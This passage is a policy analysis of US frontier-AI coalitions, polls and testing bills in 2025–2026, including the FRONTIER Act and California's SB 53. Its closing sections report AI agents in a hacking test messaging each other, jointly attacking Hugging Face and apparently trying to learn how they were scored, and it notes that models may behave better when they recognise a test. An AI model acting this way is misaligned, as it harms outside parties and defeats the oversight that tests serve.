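The institute then tried to unite a wider group around a longer text. In early January 2026 about 90 people met in a New Orleans hotel without knowing in advance who else was coming. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that they included church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives and the progressives who had drafted Sanders to run for president. The organisers deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky of the institute said that corporate interests tended to take over such meetings. At a conference in 2017 the institute had produced 23 principles with the support of Sam Altman, Elon Musk and other industry leaders.

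The result, published on 4 March, was *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Its 33 principles cover human control, monopolies, children, personal liberty and company liability. The signatories include Bannon, Beck, Rice, Bengio, the teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten, Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals, and Ralph Nader, who campaigned against Clinch River more than forty years earlier. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, signed alongside Public Citizen and the Progressive Democrats of America. The website gives totals of 908 individuals and 313 organisations, but the published list repeats some names and includes small firms with no obvious connection to AI policy.

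Only one principle is about pre-deployment testing, and it concerns chatbots. Like drugs, they "must undergo pre-deployment testing" for increased suicidal thoughts, worse mental illness, the escalation of crises and "other known harms". The principle is fairly specific about what to measure, and the word "increased" implies a comparison, perhaps between people who use a chatbot and similar people who do not. But it doesn't specify who does the testing, what level of risk is acceptable or what happens if a chatbot fails. American law specifies all three for drugs, so the comparison relies on the reputation of drug regulation without adopting its rules.

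For the most powerful systems, the signatories asked for review before development. The requirement would cover "highly autonomous" systems "where controllability is not obvious", and independent overseers would have the authority to prohibit them. This clause specifies who decides and what happens on failure more clearly than the chatbot clause does. However, reviewers would have to judge plans because the systems would not exist yet, and the Declaration does not list what the plans must show. It also sets no threshold, such as an amount of computing power, for which systems the clause covers, so a developer could claim exemption by saying that its own system was obviously controllable.

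The institute's earlier open letter, published in March 2023, was more specific about which AI systems it covered. It asked laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. This was a different kind of demand, addressed to companies, but any engineer could tell roughly which projects it covered. Bengio and Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, both signed the 2026 Declaration, so a lack of expertise does not explain its looser wording.

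Nguyen reports that even the Declaration's least popular item won the approval of 94% of those at the meeting. This may reflect real agreement, but a text can also win that much support by leaving out divisive issues. The Declaration does not mention China or copyright, although Bannon cares a great deal about China and Hollywood unions care a great deal about copyright.

The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the American labour movement, signed, but the AFL-CIO itself did not, and Nguyen's article carries a correction on this. In a separate statement, the Institute supported "the spirit" of the principles and affirmed the five headings, so its support was firmer for the headings than for the clauses. It also called for eight policies of its own, including stronger collective bargaining, copyright protection and a worker voice in AI research. None of the eight mentions testing a model before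 release. The Project Liberty Institute also attached a note, saying that provisions on liability and competition would "need elaboration" before they could become policy.

### Why start with principles?

Weingarten gave Nguyen the best defence of the Declaration's vagueness. She argued that the teachers' union could perhaps press lawmakers on child safety alone, but that it would worry them much more if it came with other unions, churches and allies from the opposing party. "And you start with a statement of principles," Weingarten said. On this view, the document is meant to show legislators how many people will support them, and the detail belongs in bills such as the FRONTIER Act or the testing bill by Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. Some of the organisers also set up a group for the next step. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, co-founded by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, has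 more than 50 member organisations and lists policy coordination among its tasks.

The defence is reasonable, because 90 people in a hotel are unlikely to write a good testing protocol, and Junk's research on European lobbying suggests that varied coalitions do well on prominent issues. Its weakness is that a legislator can endorse the principles and then vote for almost anything. In 2013, House members who were worried about surveillance could vote for an amendment that prohibited what was already illegal. If a bill has developers do their own testing, its sponsor can say that it honours the Declaration's clause on chatbots, which doesn't rule that out. The defence therefore depends on some signatories checking the later drafts, as the civil liberties lawyers did with the USA FREEDOM Act.

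Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the institute, argues that child safety is the issue most likely to lead lawmakers to require testing before release, and that they could later extend the requirement to broader risks, according to TechCrunch's *A roadmap for AI, if anyone will listen*. Parents, churches and politicians of both parties already want to protect children from chatbots. Once a law requires companies to test AI products before release, adding a test for whether they help with biological weapons is a smaller step than creating the system from scratch.

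Tobacco offers some support, since the FDA later extended its review to vapes. But a clause in the 2009 law allowed this, and a chatbot law would need one too. The tests also have little in common, so an agency could become good at one kind and have no staff for the other. Researchers have to study people to find out whether a chatbot makes teenagers more suicidal, but they have to study the model itself, preferably before its developer uses it internally, to find out whether it can break into a power company's network.

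Tegmark's plan also depends on parents staying in the coalition after they get a law on chatbots. Tobacco growers left the health groups as soon as they had their buyout. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after talking to a chatbot, seems a firmer ally, but her support has conditions. She told Curi (2026, *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI*) that parents would not give up a good version of KOSA for "a bad AI law".

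### The letter to President Trump

On 18 May 2026 Humans First, a conservative campaign group, released a letter in which more than 60 Trump supporters asked him for an executive order requiring "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier systems before deployment. The signatories included Bannon, Steinhauser, Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, and Amy Kremer, the chair of Humans First and a Tea Party activist who had helped organise the rally near the White House on 6 January 2021. About three dozen were church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*.

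This was a stricter demand than anything in the Declaration, since a model could not go into use without government approval. Bannon told Axios that the demand "takes us next level" (*60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release*). But the letter did not define a dangerous frontier system or specify a test. It compared AI with nuclear materials and aviation, where regulators have spent decades working out exact limits.

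A week earlier, a single organisation, Americans for Responsible Innovation, had sent Trump a much more detailed proposal. Its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), signed by its president, the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, proposed covering developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing for frontier training in the past year, or that earned $500 million a year from AI. The organisation chose financial thresholds because, it argued, a model's abilities increasingly depend on the software around it, so a threshold based on the model alone would soon be out of date. The review would cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, with further risks such as deceptive behaviour to be considered later. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department,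 would at least advise the reviewers.

Even this proposal set no pass mark. Carson wanted the government to develop evaluation methods first, and a developer that did not get a "greenlight" would lose federal contracts, a milder consequence than the one Humans First wanted. Still, the comparison suggests that the breadth of a coalition was not the main obstacle to detailed demands in May, since Humans First had only conservatives to please and wrote a vaguer text than a policy organisation with specialist staff did.

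Humans First was not originally a conservative group. In March it held a meeting in a New York church hall where Allen appeared with Jeremy Ornstein, known for his work in the Sunrise Movement, a left-wing climate group. A month later it relaunched as an organisation of "grassroots conservatives". The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) reports that Kremer said the original idea "just wasn't going to work" because left and right operate differently and even use different words.

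Some of Trump's allies suspected that wealthy donors were behind Humans First. The group grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, whose early funding came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz is part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has spent heavily on reducing AI risks. Critics therefore called the group "astroturf", meaning a campaign by wealthy interests disguised as a popular one. Kremer replied that the group had taken no money from Moskovitz, that Moskovitz had not funded the center for several years, and that Humans First had become independent before Kremer joined.

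The group's origins, though undisputed, are weak evidence about what its signatories believe. Bannon had been warning about AI for over a year before the letter. AI safety organisations do clearly matter as a source of ideas. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute also signed the letter, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*, and the institute organised most of the other texts and events. Research on lobbying finds that third-party brokers make alliances more likely, so the presence of one here is not surprising. But an alliance that relies so much on one organiser is easier to discredit.

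Members of the Trump administration attacked effective altruism in September. The Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called the ideology "dangerous". Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, notes that about 70% of the movement's members lean left, which makes it an easy target, and that some people feared the attacks would end the common ground between left and right on AI rules.

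The White House did not adopt the letter's demand. Trump had been about to sign a much milder order on 21 May, under which companies could volunteer their models for government testing up to 90 days before release. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he postponed it after calls from Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, his former AI adviser. Sacks reportedly worried that a later president could make the voluntary system compulsory. Tegmark's hope for chatbot testing rests on the same prediction. An order on 2 June led to a voluntary review framework, but the government kept it confidential. A coalition was still asking Trump to publish it on 9 September (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

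### What the polls asked

The campaigners often cite polls, all of which show high support for testing. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026) reports a February online survey of 1,004 likely voters, with a margin of error of 4.7 points either way. In the survey, 74% agreed that chatbots should undergo safety testing before release for risks such as increased suicidal thoughts, "similar to how drugs are tested", and 77% agreed that highly autonomous systems should require review before development and independent oversight with "genuine authority".

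The best-known result is that 80% of respondents preferred keeping humans in charge, while 10% preferred fast, lightly regulated AI. The more popular statement combined human control with protection for children, privacy rights, limits on concentrated power and company accountability. The other described rapid progress with few rules but listed no comparable benefits, such as new medicines. The result still has some value, because 73% of Trump voters chose the first statement and 14% the second, and nothing in the wording would have moved Trump voters away from their party's position without affecting other voters. The institute also took into account how well people did on attention checks, including questions about politicians who do not exist.

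In May the institute polled Republican voters. Kahn reports that 79% wanted the government to test models before release to ensure that they are safe, and 87% wanted it to have the power to block models that pose a national security threat. The stronger power may have drawn more support because the question about it concerned models already known to be threats. The hard part of the policy is finding out which models are threats.

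Other pollsters found similar unease. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 74% of Americans said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, and in a Politico poll 63% thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. These figures suggest that a vote for testing is unlikely to be unpopular, but they do not help lawmakers decide who runs the tests, how long a release may be delayed or what score is good enough. The polls on GM food labels had the same limits.

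### The Assembly and the Senate letter

On 15 September 2026 the institute brought several hundred people to Washington for the Pro-Human Assembly. The speakers included Sanders, Bannon, Blackburn, Weingarten, Garcia, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco, the actor Ashley Judd and Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chaired the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic over safety fears, also spoke. That weekend leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower development, and Trump had dismissed the warnings as exaggerated. Mike Johnson, the House speaker, thought companies, not Congress, should be responsible for safety, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026).

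Sanders and Bannon agreed that the government should restrain the companies, but not on how. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with China's president, Xi Jinping, to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" American AI from the Chinese Communist Party and cut off its supply of chips (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). Bannon also thought Congress would be too slow and wanted executive action (Stan, 2026, *Hit the brakes*), whereas Sanders and Casar were about to introduce a bill. Their positions on China are hard to combine in one policy, and a joint text on frontier AI could avoid the subject only by limiting itself to domestic rules.

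In a letter to Senate leaders the next day, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations asked the Senate to let the government, "not AI companies", set mandatory and enforceable safety standards for advanced AI. They wanted compulsory independent audits of models before deployment "both internally and externally". Internal deployment means that a company uses a model for its own work, such as writing code or running experiments, without selling it. The signatories cited incidents that summer in which models had escaped human oversight, including some models that were not for sale. They also asked Congress to set a minimum that states could exceed, returning to the 2025 dispute over federal preemption of state laws.

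| Question | Declaration, on chatbots (March 2026) | Declaration, on autonomous systems (March 2026) | Humans First letter (May 2026) | Letter to Senate leaders (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does it cover? | Chatbots | "Highly autonomous" systems that may be hard to control | "Potentially dangerous" frontier systems | "Advanced AI", with no threshold |
| What must somebody test or measure? | Suicidal thoughts, mental illness, crises and other known harms | Not stated | Not stated, though it names risks such as bioweapons | Not stated |
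| Who does it? | Not stated | Independent overseers | The government approves; no tester named | Independent auditors |
| What counts as passing? | Not stated | Not stated | Government approval | Standards that the government would write |
| What happens on failure? | Not stated | Overseers may prohibit the system | No deployment | "Enforceable" standards, with no penalty named |

The Senate letter was the most complete common text on frontier models, but a narrower group signed it. Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Common Sense Media were signatories, and the clearest representatives of the right were the Institute for Family Studies and Steinhauser's Alliance for Secure AI. Bannon, Humans First, the churches and the unions were absent. About half of the organisations, or their sister groups, had also endorsed the Declaration. This gives Weingarten's defence some support, since part of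 the wider alliance went on to write something more specific. The letter listed child safety on chatbots, the subject of the Declaration's testing clause, among several "other important measures" that deserved attention.

This coalition left a surprising amount to the government. The partners in the surveillance coalition also distrusted each other's politicians, but they insisted on involving a judge. In this coalition, progressive groups asked a federal government controlled by Trump to set standards, and did not say which agency should set them. They may have thought that the details would change too quickly for a statute, or that any binding standard was better than none. The signatories called their list a minimum, so they could still ask for more once there was a bill.

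Meanwhile, the conservative side of the alliance added its own demands. In October, Humans First published an "America First AI Policy" that included export controls and visa restrictions, as Gold reported in *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (2026). Many of Trump's populist supporters had long wanted fewer visas for Silicon Valley's foreign workers. Combining this demand with AI safety may help Kremer recruit them, but few of the progressive groups that signed the Declaration could support it.

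## The frontier AI testing bills of 2025 and 2026

The coalition letters on frontier AI left most of the technical detail to legislators, and some members of Congress had already started writing it. By early December 2026, none of their bills had become law. The bills cover broadly the same models but differ on who should test them, whether the government may stop a model, and what should happen to state laws. Neither of the two most detailed proposals sets a score that a model must reach.

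### A duty to take part

On 29 September 2025, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate. The bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing programme for advanced AI systems. The department's laboratories design American nuclear weapons, so their staff are used to secret tests.

The bill covers any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 116 days to reach the threshold. The Energy Secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it.

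Every developer of such a system would have to take part in the programme and, on request, hand over the system's code, training data and weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves). A developer that did not comply, or anyone who released a system without complying, would pay a fine of at least $1 million a day.

The department would estimate how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". Some of the incidents the bill lists, such as scheming (deceiving the people who design or operate the system), can be tested for in a laboratory. The bill also lists a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and "healthy labor markets". Including these may have helped a populist Republican and a liberal Democrat to agree, but nobody can measure them by testing one model. Its definition of losing control is broad enough to cover a system that "deviates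 from rules established by human designers or operators". A chatbot would meet that definition if it answered in English after its operator had told it to use French.

The Senate bill sets no pass mark for the tests. The department would give the developer a report on the risks it found, but the ban on release applies only to developers that stay out of the programme or withhold information. A company could therefore release a model even if the report identified serious risks. It might not have to wait for the report, since nothing in the text makes release depend on finishing the tests.

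The best defence of this design is that the bill's stated purpose is to collect evidence. Within 360 days the Energy Secretary would send Congress a plan for standards, certification and licensing, based on the test results, and would update it every year. The plan would also set out options for a crisis, which could include nationalisation if superintelligence seemed likely. Congress would then choose the pass mark using this evidence. However, Congress might never return to the subject, and the programme would end after seven years.

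### The June draft

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The draft relied on licensed private assessors instead of a government laboratory.

A large developer would have to publish a framework explaining how it identifies catastrophic risks and what it does about them. Twice a year, an independent verification organization (IVO), licensed by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, would check whether the developer followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. A developer that didn't hire an IVO, or denied it access, would face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

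The draft also contained measures on AI lessons in schools, fraud, cybersecurity, jobs data, free speech and liquid cooling for computers. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) put its length at 269 pages.

Most objections were to preemption. For three years, no state could have enforced a law "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model, whether or not the law concerned catastrophic risk. Tech Times reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The federal duties would also have lapsed after three years, and the audits would not have been due until the end of the first year, so states would have given up their own rules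 in return for about two years of federal auditing.

### What seven weeks of comments changed

On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a much shorter bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party. The bill kept only the part on frontier models, though the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) described it as belonging to the broader June framework.

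| Subject | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs an IVO? | Developers with over $500 million in revenue the previous year | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Who licenses IVOs? | The director of CAISI | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Must the IVO judge each type of catastrophe separately? | Yes | No |
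| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Emergency power to stop a model | None | Orders from the Commerce Secretary |
| Which state laws does it override? | Laws specifically regulating the development of AI models | Laws on disclosing catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports |
| How long do state laws stay overridden? | Three years | No end date |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None |

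The narrower preemption won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that works on technology. Rep. Lori Trahan's office said the July text addressed the group's central concern by leaving states free to act on child safety, privacy, consumer protection and their own purchases of AI. The office has an interest in this account, but the two texts support it, since the July bill overrides state rules only on subjects it regulates itself.

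The new clause has drawbacks that the announcement did not mention. The July preemption is narrower than the June version, but it is permanent rather than temporary. It would take effect at once, while developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and longer to hire IVOs, so California could lose the power to enforce its framework rules months before federal ones replaced them. Capitol Releases, an archive of congressional press statements, reproduced the reaction of one group that welcomed the July bill but wanted to ensure that "state laws are not preempted until their federal replacements are ready".

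The wording is also ambiguous about existing state laws. States could not adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in the covered areas, and a court might read "new" as sparing laws already on the books. But the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, names existing statutes in California, New York and Illinois as the clause's targets.

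The July bill divides developers into three tiers. Any company that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on the model when it releases it, and must report serious incidents. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a framework and hire an auditor each year to check that the company follows it. Only companies in the top tier need an IVO to judge whether the framework is adequate. A company earning $1.5 billion a year would have needed an IVO under the June draft but not under the July bill, because its three-year revenue of $4.5 billion is below the top tier's threshold.

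The Under Secretary could raise these thresholds by regulation but never lower them. This works well if ordinary models keep getting bigger, but poorly if developers learn to get dangerous abilities out of smaller training runs. The FRONTIER Act seems to anticipate that possibility, since it requires the Under Secretary to consider efficiency gains.

The changes did not satisfy everyone who had asked for them. Americans for Responsible Innovation published *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

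### What a developer has to prove

IVOs apply the same standard in both texts. A company has "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" if its precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do this by helping to make or release a weapon of mass destruction or a cyber weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

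The definition of catastrophe is quite precise, but the benchmark is harder to apply. Suppose an IVO expects $50 billion in benefits from a model and puts the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe at 1%. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. At 10%, the expected loss is $100 billion and the model fails. Nobody can reliably tell 1% from 10% for an event that has never happened, so the result would depend mostly on the assessor's judgement. The benchmark also allows more risk from a more useful model, and the text does not specify whose benefits count. The public health standard for new tobacco products has a similar gap.

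IVOs would supply the missing detail themselves. To get a licence, an organisation must submit a plan with the benchmarks, measurements and methods it would use, and the Under Secretary must find every element adequate. Different IVOs could therefore use different tests. Developers would choose which IVO to hire and might look for a lenient one, as companies sometimes do with accountants. The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent this with conflict-of-interest rules and annual GAO reports on whether IVOs are independent of the industry.

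The IVO then gets access to the company's records, staff and systems, and reports at least every six months. The company has 14 days to describe how it will respond to any recommended changes, and the IVO has seven days after that to give its opinion on whether the response is adequate. Within 30 days of getting the report, the company must send a summary of the findings to the Under Secretary and publish the report with sensitive parts removed.

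A company that falls short of the benchmark pays no penalty. The fines of up to $1 million a day apply to companies that don't hire an IVO, refuse it access, skip a report or mislead the government. If an IVO finds the precautions inadequate and the company declines to improve them, the bill relies mainly on publicity. The Under Secretary might be able to close this gap, because the regulations on IVOs must include "circumstances mandating corrective action", but it is unclear whether that phrase refers to developers or IVOs.

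The IVO faces the harsher consequences. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if a model the IVO verified turns out to fail the benchmark, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the company ignored. This gives IVOs a strong reason to report problems, but perhaps also to recommend every precaution they can think of.

Each company must follow its own framework and can be fined for breaking it. The framework must set out the thresholds at which the company considers a model potentially catastrophic. A developer that promised not to release a model above some level of hacking ability would break federal law by releasing one. But it could weaken the promise first, as long as it published a justification within 30 days of the change. The Under Secretary would write minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days, and any firmer limit would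 probably have to come from those requirements.

Neither version requires anyone outside the company to test a model before release. The company must publish its own risk assessment by the time it releases a model, but the IVO visits on a regular schedule that isn't tied to releases, and it assesses the company's precautions as a whole. The September letter to Senate leaders requested audits before deployment, and the House bill replaces these with regular assessments of the company. The assessments also cover models that a developer uses only internally, which testing before release would not cover.

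### Power to stop a model

The July bill's most forceful addition is the emergency order, which would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending.

The Secretary would normally begin with a provisional order, after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger was too imminent to wait, the Secretary could skip the notice. The company would have ten days to request a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. The provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, with a new finding each time. Violating an order could bring a penalty of $10 million a day, and wilful violators could face up to ten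 years in prison.

The Secretary can use this power to issue a provisional order without any assessment, and must apply a technical method before a final order only if the department has published one. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must alert the Secretary within 72 hours, which gives the assessments some force. But if a model failed the ordinary benchmark by a wide margin without creating an imminent risk, nobody could stop it under this section.

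Critics on both sides have reason to worry about giving one presidential appointee such discretion. The bill limits it by requiring notice to Congress within three days and allowing a court in Washington to overturn final orders. It also makes these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would limit the kind of improvisation that *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) describes. In June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around their safeguards. The FRONTIER Act might still allow this if the department relied on ordinary export rules, but the point is open to legal dispute.

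Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed another bipartisan bill on the same day the FRONTIER Act appeared. It would give the Department of Homeland Security the shutdown power over AI systems capable of causing "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The bill cited an attack that month in which OpenAI's models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own. The government could also restrict a model without shutting it down, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

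In response to the Hugging Face attack, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, also wanted to add containment rules to that bill and hoped for a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). The July text would already require companies to report a loss of control, but its list of what a framework must cover does not include keeping a model inside its test environment.

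### The other proposals

On 16 September Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders to act on AI immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026)). A day later Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. In June the House Science Committee approved a bill that would put CAISI, the federal testing office, into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would give the office a firmer legal basis but would not require anyone to submit a model to it.

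The Senate made no more progress. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed a bill to create a safety board with 45 days of access to models, but Ted Cruz blocked it on 29 September. Talks between Cruz, the Republican leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, stalled. Marsha Blackburn combined AI rules with children's safety and other subjects in a single bill, while Obernolte and Trahan were finding it easier to win support for a shorter one.

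Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced the strictest proposal in September, a ban on superintelligence. Reason reported in November that the bill would also ban systems with a list of "precursor" traits and pause the development of advanced AI. The list makes the bill more specific than the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement. But the bill has two progressive sponsors and no well-known Republican sponsor, so the left-right support for the 2025 statement has not carried over.

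On 19 November Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act with Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Most of this resembles the FRONTIER Act. The main difference is that states could go further. Jacobs described this as "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy also praised it. The sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text. Trahan released her revisions to the FRONTIER Act on the same day.

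Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so their sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them under Democratic majorities.

### State laws and voluntary promises

States passed their own laws while Congress was still debating. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, also covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts most of its duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework, assess catastrophic risk, and publish a summary of the results when they release a model. They must explain how far they used outside evaluators, but do not have to use any. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million. The June draft in Congress borrowed the revenue threshold, and both House texts define a catastrophe with California's figures of 50 people and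 $1 billion.

As passed in June 2025, New York's RAISE Act would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it, and the amendments removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. Developers have 72 hours to report a serious incident, a deadline the FRONTIER Act later adopted. The office of Rep. Lori Trahan groups a third statute, Illinois's SB 315, with the other two as a closely related law on frontier safety.

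States also have powers outside these statutes. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the company's safeguards were inadequate. The FRONTIER Act would preserve general laws that do not target AI developers, so a suit like this could continue under the bill if it relied on those laws, but probably not if it relied on SB 53.

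The Trump administration preferred voluntary arrangements. Mills reports that the executive order of 2 June expressly ruled out compulsory licensing before release. A White House accord in September was also voluntary. Companies can decline to make such promises, but the promises they do make can have legal effects. A firm that promises tests and skips them could face accusations of deception. After the midterm elections, *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale's advice to clients, told companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that they match what the company tells Congress, regulators and state attorneys general.

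| Question | Hawley-Blumenthal bill (2025) | FRONTIER Act, IVO assessments (2026) | FRONTIER Act, emergency orders (2026) | California's SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does it cover? | Systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same models, with most duties on developers earning over $500 million a year |
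| What must somebody test or measure? | The likelihood of incidents such as loss of control and scheming | Whether the company's precautions are adequate | Whether the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk, by the developer's own method |
| Who does it? | The Energy Department, with outside assessors where feasible | A licensed IVO | The Commerce Secretary | The developer |
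| What counts as passing? | Not stated | Expected benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | No present or impending catastrophic risk | The developer's own thresholds |
| What happens on failure? | A report; fines only for not taking part | A published report and recommended changes | Suspension or restriction for 90 days at a time | Fines for breaking the published framework |

### Are the disputes technical?

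The 10²⁶ threshold is the most technical figure in these texts and the least disputed. It appears in the Senate bill, both House texts and California's law. The sponsors have instead disagreed about authority.

The dispute over preemption is about who governs an important industry and is hardly technical. It also divides Republicans, as it did in 2025. The June draft justified preemption by calling AI development a matter of "national economic significance". Supporters of preemption can make one practical argument, that fifty different state test protocols would waste the time of the few qualified testers. That problem is mostly hypothetical, because California and New York do not prescribe a protocol.

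Both government and private testers have advantages. Some tests need government staff, because an outside company may not be allowed to know the nuclear secrets it would need to judge whether a model reveals them. Private organisations may find it easier to hire specialists and keep up with new models. The choice between them depends as much on distrust as on skill. People who fear that companies will choose friendly assessors tend to prefer a government laboratory, and people who fear political interference from whoever is president have a reason to prefer an IVO. Depending on the bill, the Energy Department, the Commerce Department or Homeland Security would lead the work, and the choice of department also affects which congressional committee oversees it.

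The deepest disagreement is over the power to block a model. Part of the disagreement is technical, because an official needs some standard for deciding when to act. The FRONTIER Act avoids most of that difficulty by reserving the power for emergencies, which nearly everyone agrees the government should be able to stop. The Act would still allow a model that nobody could vouch for to go on sale, which the rule Humans First proposed in May would prevent.

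### Are the tests good enough to require?

The strongest technical objection is that reliable tests for catastrophic risk do not yet exist. A test can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but a poor score may only mean that the testers did not prompt the model well. A user with better software around the model might succeed where they failed. Developers also keep changing models after release.

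Rare behaviour is especially hard to find. Suppose a model tries to escape its controls once in every 10,000 tasks. A test of 1,000 tasks would miss this about nine times out of ten, but if customers gave the model a million tasks a day, it would try to escape about 100 times a day. Testers can run more tasks, but they also have to guess which situations would provoke the behaviour, and a model may recognise a test and behave better than usual.

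The Hugging Face attack began during a test of hacking skills. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. The test revealed a dangerous ability, but it also harmed an outside company, and its score would have been worthless if the agents had found what they were looking for. A law that requires more testing would need to set rules for where the tests take place.

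These problems are a poor argument for doing nothing, because today's tests can still support a rule that restricts models after a bad result. If a model breaks into a well-defended network during a test, that is good evidence that it can do so, however crude the test was. A clean result deserves much less trust, so a rule that treats it as proof of safety cannot work with today's tests. An IVO's finding that a company's precautions are acceptable comes closer to a certificate of safety, so it is the part of the FRONTIER Act most open to the objection.

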